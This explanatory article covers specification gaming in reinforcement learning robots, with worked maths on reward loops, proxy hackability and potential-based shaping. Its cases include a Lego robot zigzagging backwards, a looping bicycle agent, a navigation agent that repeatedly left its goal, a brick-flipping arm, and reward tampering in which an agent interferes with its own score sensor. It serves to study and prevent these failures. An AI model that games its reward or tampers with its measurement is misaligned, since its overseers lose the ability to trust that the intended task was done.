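# Specification gaming by reinforcement learning agents in physical robot tasks

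## What does it mean for a robot to game its reward?

In a 2019 video, the programmer Code Bullet tried to teach a simulated robot to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe the case in *Specification gaming* (2020), by which time they had collected about 60 similar examples.

Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, or reward hacking. It occurs in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers choose the reward to stand for something they want done, such as walking or clearing a table. This often works well enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) lists champion-level drone racing and the walking controllers of commercial four-legged robots among the successes.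 But the learning algorithm uses only the reward, so if an easier behaviour also earns it, training can settle on that behaviour instead.

### How a robot learns from reward

At each step, the robot and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of relevant objects. The policy, usually a neural network, takes the robot's sensor readings of that state and outputs an action, such as a motor command. The action changes the state, and a reward function assigns the result a number, called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

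The cycle repeats until the attempt, or episode, ends. Either time runs out or a stopping rule applies; many simulated walking tasks, for instance, stop when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The record of one attempt, with its states, actions and rewards, is a rollout, or trajectory. Adding up its rewards gives the return, and the usual formula gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

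Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average of G over the rollouts the policy might produce. How sensible a rollout looks on video affects G only if the reward function measures it.

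A simple reaching task shows how much the choice of reward matters. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task for a simulated Fetch robot arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm has to move its gripper to a random point up to 15 cm from the start along each axis. According to *Reach*, Farama's documentation page for the current software, the policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the target's coordinates. It chooses a small displacement 25 times a second, and the episode stops after 50 steps, or two seconds.

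The task comes with two rewards. The sparse reward is 0 when the gripper is within 5 cm of the target and −1 at every other step. A rollout in which the gripper arrives after 20 steps and stays there totals −20 before discounting. One in which it never arrives totals −50, even if it hovers 6 cm from the target throughout. The dense reward is the negative of the distance in metres, so hovering at 6 cm earns −0.06 a step and hovering at 20 cm earns −0.20. Because this reward is higher the closer the gripper gets, the algorithm has a signal to learn from before its first success. Designers often provide the same help by keeping the reward for finishing and adding a shaping reward for apparent progress.

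### Why the reward is usually a proxy

Designers seldom train a robot on the outcome they care about. They use a proxy reward instead. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), designers often cannot avoid this because the true objective may come up too rarely to learn from or may be too hard to specify.

*Shaping in Practice* (2017), which describes a physical one-legged hopping robot, explains why rare rewards make learning difficult. Suppose a legged robot receives a reward only for reaching a certain place within a time limit. A policy that falls over at once and one that hops on the spot both score zero, although hopping is the better start. On hardware, failed attempts can also break the robot. A common remedy is shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress, but Plappert and colleagues noticed in their simulated tasks that a dense reward "biases the policy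 towards a specific strategy". A robot hand that has to rotate an object might do best to get a proper grip first, but a reward for closeness to the final orientation encourages it to turn the object straight away.

Their results also show that dense rewards are not always necessary. The reaching task was easy with either kind of reward. On the harder tasks, a standard algorithm usually learned more easily from dense rewards. The same algorithm did best with sparse rewards once the researchers added hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats the place a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal.

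The other difficulty is measurement. A computer can calculate the distance between two objects from their positions, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, but it needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) builds much of its discussion around a fictional office-cleaning robot with this problem. The robot's cameras give an imperfect view of part of the office, so its designers might reward it for seeing no mess. It can then earn full reward by blocking its own view. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean. A person who inspected the office for hours would judge better, but nobody can do that for every training attempt.

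A proxy can also seem reliable until a robot is trained to maximize it. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that an office gets cleaner the more bleach the robot uses, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

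### Training in simulation and on hardware

Most of the examples so far are simulated or invented. Simulation dominates because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can be unsafe. Tang and colleagues distinguish three approaches to this problem. Some groups train a policy in a simulator and put it on the robot unchanged, some then train it further on the robot, and others do not use a simulator.

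Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, tried the first and last routes with a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kg. To train the physical robot, they hung a webcam overhead to track a printed marker on its torso. The reward at each step was the distance the torso had moved in the rewarded direction since the previous step. Whenever the robot left a circle of 30 cm radius, the rewarded direction flipped back towards the centre, so the robot could walk back and forth without anyone carrying it. Two quite different learning algorithms both produced walking in about an hour.

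This reward is also a proxy, because it depends only on where a marker went, not on what the legs did. The researchers still report plausible-looking gaits, so a crude reward does not always lead to gaming.

They also ran policies trained in a simulator on the physical robot with no further learning. All of them walked in the right direction, but the one with the highest return in simulation came sixth. Return in a simulator is thus an imperfect guide to performance on the physical robot, even when no policy has exploited anything. For every case of gaming, it therefore matters where the policy was trained and where the behaviour appeared, which are sometimes different. *CriticHack* (2026), for example, tests policies trained in simulation on a physical Franka Research 3 arm and counts how often they acted on the wrong object.

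### What counts as gaming

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" broadly to cover the reward, any shaping rewards and the training environment, including assumptions the designer never wrote down. The sliding robot's behaviour fits this definition because its task relied on a false assumption about the simulator's physics.

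Surprise alone doesn't show that an agent has gamed its reward, because good solutions can be surprising too. Go experts did not expect Move 37, a pivotal move that the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Nobody expected a simulated arm to flip a Lego brick over instead of stacking it, either. Krakovna and colleagues place both on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. The judgement depends on what the designer intended, which the reward function captures only incompletely. It also depends on the purpose of the exercise. They note that a clever loophole is a good sign for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises a given reward. The definition excludes goal misgeneralisation, in which the training reward was correct but the policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

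The definition of gaming does not require an intention to deceive, though the word suggests one. A policy turns sensor readings into actions, and training reinforces whatever behavior raised the return. Amodei and colleagues write that a loophole is, for the agent, "simply how the environment works", and so is as valid a way to earn reward as any other. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about programs that played the dungeon game NetHack. The programs stayed near the entrance killing monsters for points and made no progress towards the end of the game, but they "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

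### Flawed rewards, loose environments and tampering

Dharna and colleagues sort cases by where the loophole lies. In some, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent earns it through legitimate moves that don't achieve what the designer intended. In others, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has too few constraints, so the agent can avoid the task by exploiting a bug or a missing rule. In one of their examples of a missing rule, researchers looking for varied ways for a simulated humanoid robot to walk removed the rule that ended an episode when its torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

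Distinguishing flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment helps researchers decide which to change. But the reward and the environment define the task together, and changing either would often solve the problem. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding agents picked up a wall and kept running away with it across an endless plain. The researchers fenced in the plain and also added a penalty for leaving it. In a StarCraft II combat exercise, agents learned to run out of the zone in which they had control, after which the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers had penalised the handover instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

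Reward tampering, also called wireheading, is more drastic because the agent alters the process that produces the reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute every reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with it. Their example is a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score.

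*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reproduces the idea in simulation. An arm learns to reach for targets, and one region of its workspace acts as a button that changes the reward while the arm holds it. Random movement almost never uncovers this, but a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered it once a target happened to fall inside the region. A second task imitates a faulty motion sensor on a legged robot by adding a bonus of ten times the contact force when the robot moves fast while hitting the ground hard. The algorithm that received this bonus did worse on the original reward than one that never received it. The results show that ordinary training will exploit loopholes of this kind, but they give little evidence of how often robots encounter them, because the researchers planted both.

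In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues distinguished tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent gets inappropriately high reward without tampering. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call that distinction "somewhat imprecise" and treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. If the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise them like any other effect. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes could be described as either tampering or reward gaming.

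### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J_true(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J_proxy(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward can be hacked if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are called unhackable.

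The paper's example is an imaginary robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The return is the sum of the values of the cleaned rooms.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Choices compared | Proxy returns | True returns | Verdict on the pair of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
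| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | attic / bedroom and kitchen | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic / bedroom and kitchen | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 | hackable |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom / kitchen | 2 / 1 | 2.5 / 2 | unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom / kitchen | 2 / 1 | 2.5 / 3 | hackable |

In the first two rows, the designer leaves rooms out. Omitting the kitchen is harmless because a clean kitchen adds at most 1 to the true return, which can cancel a one-room lead on the proxy but never reverse it. Omitting the bedroom as well is a mistake because the proxy then gives a higher return for a clean attic than for the other two rooms combined. In the last two rows, the designer includes every room but ignores how much each is worth. This works when the kitchen is worth 2 but fails when it is worth 3. The proxy is the same in both rows, so nobody could find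 the flaw by inspecting the proxy alone.

Even the safe rows are safe only because the robot has just eight policies. Suppose the robot in the first row can also choose its actions at random. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a return of 1 on both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for an expected return of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so the pair is hackable. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and small changes in those frequencies can nearly always raise one reward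 while lowering the other.

By this standard almost every reward in robotics is hackable, including the Open Ant's. The standard is strict because Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume anything about which policies training will pass through. A single bad pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if no real training run would meet that pair. Experiments are needed to measure how often training does go wrong. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for a range of environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

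## Why do some robots repeat a rewarded step instead of finishing the task?

In some of the oldest known cases of gaming, a robot collects the same reward again and again. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes one such case in a small physical robot built from Lego, which ran a standard learning algorithm called Sarsa on board. The robot earned reward for staying on a marked path. Its only actions were forward, left and right, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of them. Instead of following the path around its bends, it learned to drive along the first straight stretch, back up, and drive along it again.

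Some robots repeat a rewarded step because they are in a reward loop, a cycle of states that gives net positive reward each time the robot completes it. The Lego robot was rewarded for staying on the path, and it did, but its reward did not depend on reaching the other end.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute had run into the same problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty for the rest of the circle. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that a bicycle is also very stable when it rides in a circle of the right size, so the loop was easy to ride.

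Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known "bugs" of this sort to the mathematical form of the shaping reward. They also relay a case from robot soccer, probably simulated, in which the designers rewarded the player for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The player learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

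A robot gains from repeating a rewarded step only if the step can be rewarded more than once and the robot can return to it while losing less reward than the step gives. The simulated bicycle could return without any penalty. The Lego robot also found a way to return, although its list of actions seemed to rule that out.

Repeating a rewarded step is a problem when the robot should reach a place and stop, but it can also be the intended behavior. The physical Open Ant robot earned its reward by walking back and forth across the same small circle, which its designers wanted because walking was the whole task.

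### When looping pays more than finishing

Suppose a robot can go round a small loop that takes it past a marker every 4 steps, and the marker pays +1 each time. Finishing the task takes 20 steps, pays a bonus B and ends the episode, so no reward can follow it. The discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward that arrives at step 4 then counts for γ⁴ of its face value, and looping for ever is worth

γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁴) ≈ 24.4

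Going straight to the finish is worth γ²⁰B, or about 0.818B, so looping is the better policy until B exceeds 24.4 / 0.818, which is about 29.8. With a reward of 1 for the marker and 20 for the finish, a robot that maximised reward perfectly would never reach the finish, even though the designer may think these values make finishing the clear priority.

Going round a few times and then finishing doesn't change the comparison. If the robot makes n rounds first, its return is

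(1 − γ⁴ⁿ) × 24.4 + γ⁴ⁿ × 0.818B

The return from repeating the rewarded step for a while and then finishing the task is a weighted average of the returns from finishing immediately and from repeating the step forever, so it can't be higher than both. If repeating the step once before finishing increases the return, repeating it again increases the return further.

The size of the bonus that the designer needs depends heavily on the discount factor:

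| Discount factor γ | Looping for ever | Finishing at once | Finishing is better if B exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.122B | 15.7 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 0.358B | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 24.4 | 0.818B | 29.8 |
| 0.999 | 249.4 | 0.980B | 254.4 |

Between the last two rows, γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, making the agent more far-sighted. The threshold rises from about 30 to about 254 because the agent can collect the loop's reward indefinitely but the bonus only once. With γ = 0.999, the agent gives substantial weight to hundreds of future rounds that it would almost ignore with γ = 0.99, so the loop's value rises about tenfold. The discounted value of the bonus rises only from 0.818B to 0.980B, since it can't exceed B.

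At the top of the table, where γ = 0.9, the threshold is higher than at 0.95 because a bonus 20 steps away keeps only 12 per cent of its value. Raising the discount factor may therefore help or hurt a robot that neglects a distant goal. In this example, it helps up to about 0.946 and hurts after that.

Real episodes usually have a time limit, which caps the reward from looping but can make it harder to choose a bonus for finishing. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and rewards are not discounted. Looping throughout yields 250, and finishing at once yields the bonus, B. If B is above 5, a robot that can keep track of time does best by looping for 980 steps and then finishing at the last moment, for a total reward of 245 + B. No bonus is large enough to make it finish promptly, because finishing early always means giving up markers it could have collected first.

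When a task has no finish, an agent may repeat a step because that earns reward faster than doing the task as intended. A simple example is LapGridWorld, a simulated grid with a rectangular track. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, built it to test whether an agent could learn unstated constraints from demonstrations. They wanted the agent to travel clockwise, and it earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a tile marked with a golden dollar. The ordinary agent stepped back and forth on one such tile and collected more points than the expert that went round the track. Stepping off a tile and back on earns 3 points every two steps, and a lap can match that rate only if at least half its tiles give points.

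The best-known example of an agent repeating a rewarded step comes from a video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

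The boat differs from the Lego robot in that the game itself put the targets back. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a route may be a sensible way to get it to follow the route, but if the items reappear, the agent can keep collecting them instead of finishing. They describe a similar case in StarCraft II, where designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields regenerate. Instead of destroying these units, the agents let their shields recover and then shot at them again.

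### Shaping that does not pay for loops

The bicycle's designers could have removed the loop by charging the agent for riding away from the goal exactly what they paid it for riding closer. Ng and colleagues generalised this idea. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

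F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the robot receives it on top of the original reward. To see what this does, add up the shaping rewards over a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and all that remains of it is

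γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy that starts there therefore gets the same total shaping reward, whether it loops or heads for the goal. Adding the same amount to every policy's return doesn't change how the policies rank, so this kind of shaping passes even the strict test of Skalse and colleagues.

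The bicycle can still receive a positive shaping reward for standing still, which a designer might mistake for an incentive to idle. Suppose its potential is minus its distance to the goal in metres, and it stays 100 metres away with γ = 0.99. Each step then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = +1. Discounted over an endless episode, these rewards add up to 100. A bicycle that rides straight to the goal also collects 100 in shaping reward, only sooner, so the original reward still determines which behaviour is better.

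That last claim requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero. If an episode ends at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero, and it may differ from one ending to another. Suppose a designer sets Φ to the number of markers a robot has passed, and the robot passes five and then falls over, which ends the episode. If the fallen state keeps a potential of 5, the robot keeps nearly all of the shaping reward it has earned. Falling over after five markers then earns more than falling over after none, although both may be worth zero in the original task. If the fallen state has a potential of zero, the final step gives a shaping reward of −5, which cancels the shaping reward from the markers. The robot gets the same deduction when it finishes properly, but it also receives the bonus.

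According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that any other shaping reward "may yield suboptimal policies" unless the designer knows more about the task. The marker that gives +1 every 4 steps isn't a difference of potentials, since a robot can return to the same state with a net gain in reward, but with B at 40 and γ at 0.99 it doesn't change the best policy. However, a designer would have to do this calculation for every loop the robot might find, and most robots have far too many possible loops for that.

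Potentials are often easy to write down, and Ng and colleagues give methods for constructing them from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals. Measuring them on a physical robot can be harder. The natural potential for the Lego robot would have been its distance along the path, but its few sensors could not determine its position, so rewarding position was infeasible. The robot instead received an added reward for choosing the forward action. This makes zigzagging backwards less attractive, but it rewards the command even if the robot makes no progress.

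How much a potential helps depends on how good it is. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for some common algorithms, a potential has the same effect as a set of initial guesses. These algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return they expect from each action in each state. A learner that starts with Q-values taken from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without them and receives the shaping reward. This helps explain why the method is safe, since experience can correct a wrong initial guess. It also suggests that a robot given a poor potential will spend time trying actions whose initial Q-values were too high.

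Potential-based shaping protects against mistakes in the shaping reward, but it can't fix a mistake in the original reward. In CoastRunners, the game score was the whole reward, and the agent could score more by circling in a lagoon than by finishing the race. Adding potential-based shaping to that score would have preserved the ranking of policies, so circling would still have ranked above finishing.

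### A navigation agent that kept leaving its goal

In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) found a loop in a reward that at least three earlier navigation agents had used. Their agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building, simulated in Habitat, and has to find the spot where a given photograph was taken. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 1 metre of the spot in at most 1,000 steps.

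The reward came from a 2022 paper by Al-Halah and colleagues, who wanted agents to end up facing the goal as well as standing near it. In the version that Yadav and colleagues trained with, stopping within the 1-metre goal radius pays 5, and stopping there while facing the goal to within 25 degrees pays another 5. Each step costs 0.01. The agent also receives the reduction in its walking distance to the goal, and one more shaping term rewards it for turning:

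[d_t < r_g] × (θ_{t−1} − θ_t)

Here d_t is the distance to the goal at step t, r_g is the goal radius, and θ_t is the angle in radians between the agent's heading and the goal. The bracket equals 1 inside the radius and 0 outside it. So an agent inside the radius earns reward for turning towards the goal and loses reward for turning away, while turning outside it has no effect on this reward.

The agent learned to enter the radius while facing away from the goal, turn to face it, leave, turn around outside and come back in. It never used the stop action. If each round takes 20 steps and collects a net quarter turn, the agent gains π/2, or about 1.57, minus 0.20 in step penalties. In 1,000 steps it could make 50 rounds and earn about 68 before discounting, compared with 10 for a perfect stop.

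The bracket breaks the rule. Without it, θ_{t−1} − θ_t is a difference between two states, so the penalty for turning away from the goal, earlier or later, would cancel the reward for turning towards it. The bracket sets this term to zero outside the radius, so the agent can collect the reward for turning towards the goal inside the radius and turn back outside it without a penalty. The distance term applies both inside and outside the radius, so the agent gains nothing from it by going in and out.

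Yadav and colleagues replaced the angle with a new quantity, θ̂. Inside the radius θ̂ equals the angle to the goal. Outside, it is always π, the value for facing directly away. The shaping term becomes θ̂_{t−1} − θ̂_t, with no bracket, and leaving the radius now has a price:

| What the agent does | Original turning reward | Corrected turning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the radius facing directly away | 0 | 0 |
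| Turns to face the goal | +π | +π |
| Leaves the radius | 0 | −π |
| Turns round outside | 0 | 0 |
| Whole round | +π | 0 |

The potential Φ here is −θ̂. The correction differs slightly from the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe, because it leaves out the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.99, an agent that collects π now and gives it back ten steps later gains about 0.3 after discounting. Repeating this still isn't worthwhile. Because θ̂ always lies between 0 and π, the discounted total of the turning reward can never exceed π, however many rounds the agent makes. The agent gets more by turning to the goal once and staying there, and still more by stopping.

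The condition on terminal states does not hold exactly either. An agent that stops outside the radius ends with a potential of −π, whereas one that stops facing the goal ends with a potential near zero and keeps the π it earned. This changes the task, but it favours the ending the designers wanted.

In the experiments with the original reward, the training reward rose sharply after about 300 million of the 500 million training steps, while the success rate in unseen buildings dropped. With the corrected reward, performance improved steadily. Yadav and colleagues report results from the point in training where each agent had its highest success rate, which was 76.5 per cent with the original reward and 82.0 per cent with the corrected one. On a measure that gives less credit for roundabout routes, the scores were 44.1 and 58.7. These figures probably understate the damage from the original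 reward, because the looping agent got worse after its peak.

They also tested the change on a smaller network that they trained from scratch. Its success rate barely changed, from 60.6 to 59.9 per cent, but its score for efficient routes rose from 27.9 to 33.5. They do not report that this smaller agent looped, so the corrected reward may also improve training for agents that have not found the loophole.

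### Why training finds loops and then keeps them

The calculations so far show which policy is best under a given reward, but training may not find that policy. A robot can get stuck repeating a rewarded step even when the bonus for finishing is large enough to make finishing the better policy, because the bonus cannot affect what the robot learns until it has finished the task at least once.

At the start of training, the robot acts more or less at random. Suppose that in the marker example it chooses among three actions at each step, and that only one sequence leads to the marker and only one to the finish. It has a 1 in 81 chance of getting the four actions to the marker right, and about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of getting all twenty actions to the finish right. Real tasks are easier because many routes lead to the same place, but the robot still tends to find rewards much earlier when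 they take fewer steps to reach.

Training then makes the finish harder to discover. Whenever the robot earns the marker's reward, the algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to it, and other actions become rarer. Suppose the robot has to take three particular actions in a row to leave the loop. If it chooses randomly among three actions at each step, the chance is 1 in 27. Once training has reduced the probability of each required action to 5 per cent, the chance is 1 in 8,000. The robot also spends more of each episode in the loop, so its rollouts contain less and less about the rest of the environment. The algorithm learns only from those rollouts, so if none of them includes the finish, raising the finishing bonus from 30 to 1,000 has no effect.

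A robot may go in circles because the bonus for finishing is too small, or because it has never finished. In the first case, raising the bonus or fixing the shaping reward will help. In the second, the designer needs to help the robot reach the end, for example by starting some attempts close to it. The designer can usually tell which explanation is right by checking the logs for a rollout that reached the finish.

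Dharna and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that settled for an easy reward in this way. Its designer wanted it to explore the world of *Pokémon Red*, where major rewards may be tens of thousands of actions apart, and so rewarded it for reaching screens that looked different from earlier ones. The agent quickly left the room where it started, but then stopped at a spot in the first town where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing slightly new images. Staying there was much easier than going on to the next town. After the designer raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

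The loop that Yadav and colleagues found appeared much later in training. The agent received the turning reward only within a metre of the goal, so it had to be able to find the goal before it could learn to repeatedly leave and return. They suspect that earlier users of the same reward missed the flaw because it becomes apparent only in large enough experiments.

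## How can a robot satisfy a measurement without doing the task?

A robot can collect reward without doing the task, even if it doesn't repeat a cycle of actions. Many hand-written rewards measure a single physical quantity, such as height or speed, because that quantity normally changes when the robot does the task, but an easier action may change it too.

Popov, Heess and colleagues encountered this problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). Their simulated arm was supposed to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, but at one stage it flipped the brick over instead.

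### The arm that flipped a brick

The simulated arm had six joints and three fingers, and it closely matched a Jaco arm in the researchers' lab. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. A sparse reward for stacked bricks taught the arm nothing, so the researchers added rewards for the earlier stages:

| Stage | Condition for the reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
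| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

The fullest version also had two smooth terms. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its destination.

The grasp term rewarded the arm for flipping the brick because it depended on height, not on whether the fingers held anything. Popov and colleagues reasoned that a brick 3 cm up is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick", which is true if the whole brick is that high. But a program has to measure height at a particular point, and they report that they used the wrong one. Krakovna and colleagues identify it as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, evidently high enough to count as a grasp even when the fingers let go.

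The grasp term gave a fixed reward for raising the brick's bottom face above 3 cm. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "was rewarded for the height of the bottom face", which sounds as if more height earned more reward. If the reward had grown with height, the arm would have done better to put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, or to hold it as high as it could. Because the reward was fixed, flipping the brick on the table was as good as any other way of passing the threshold.

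Flipping the brick still earned less reward than stacking, so an arm that maximised its reward perfectly would have stacked the bricks. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 stacked reliably. A return that high is possible in a 150-step episode only if the arm receives the reward at every step while its condition holds. By flipping the brick, the arm could earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 from the grasp term. Even if the flip also triggered the term for carrying the brick, which never exceeds 0.5, the total could not pass 75.

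Stacking is harder for the arm to discover than flipping. The arm can flip a brick just by tipping it, but to stack one it has to grip the brick, lift it, line it up with the other and let go, and it gets the full reward only at the end. A flipped brick also has its studs facing down, so the arm would have to turn it back over, and lose the grasp reward while doing so, before it could stack it properly.

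Arms that grasped the brick as intended could get stuck at the same stage. With rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking but no smooth terms, they learned to grasp but not to stack. Popov and colleagues describe one arm that did not stack because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 60 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 15 in total. Trying to stack it earns nothing for 5 steps, then 1 per step for the other 55 if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. Trying to stack has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 27 per cent of the time, and an arm early in training won't succeed that often. In another failure, the arm picked up the brick with a grip that made stacking impossible, because the grasp reward was the same for any grip.

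The paper identifies the mistake behind the flip but doesn't give the corrected formula. One fix would be to measure the height of the brick's centre, which is the same whether the brick is upright or upside down. Standing a long brick on its end could still raise the centre, so the threshold would have to account for that. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the finished stack, in which the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and the bottom face is aligned with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

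Popov and colleagues also avoided the need for intermediate rewards by starting episodes at random points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, so the learner sometimes began with the brick nearly in place. The sparse stacking reward was then enough for the arm to learn the task in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. In the final tests, trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions.

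All of this happened in simulation, but the flip did not depend on a simulator bug, since a physical brick can also lie upside down. A physical robot, however, isn't automatically given the brick's exact position, and Popov and colleagues warn that measuring it may take extra equipment. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues later trained physical robots to stack objects directly from camera images, without a simulator or human demonstrations.

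### Why the rule for ending an episode matters

Designers also specify a task through rules outside the reward function. In simulated walking, a common rule ends the episode when the robot's torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes about until time runs out, losing reward for the energy it uses. The algorithm scores each step partly by the rewards that follow it, so the thrashing lowers the scores of the good early steps. Ending the episode at the fall prevents this.

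The rule also determines how much reward a robot can earn on the floor. Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and a robot earns 5 per step for walking and 3 for sliding along the floor. A sliding robot drops below the height limit at step 20, while a robot still learning to walk falls at step 200 and earns nothing afterwards.

| Behaviour | Return with the height rule | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
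| Skilled walking | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Beginner's walking | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sliding | 60 | 3,000 |

The reward function is the same in both columns, and skilled walking earns the most in each. But without the rule, a robot that can't yet walk well earns three times as much by sliding as by walking, so training may lead it towards better sliding.

Ending episodes early can also make failure score higher than success when each step carries a negative reward. In the simulated reaching task of Plappert and colleagues, the sparse reward is −1 for each step the arm is away from the target, so an arm that arrives after 20 steps and stays there totals −20. If a designer added a rule that ended the episode whenever the arm left its workspace, an arm that left after 5 steps would total −5 and outscore the one that reached the target. The actual task avoids this because every episode lasts 50 steps.

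A height rule can hide a problem, as the humanoid that slid along on its hips shows. In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to move forward stably without wasting energy. Their method collects many policies, sorts them by the proportion of time each foot touches the ground, and keeps the best one it finds for each combination. For example, one of the humanoid's gaits was a fast jump with the left foot down 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent.

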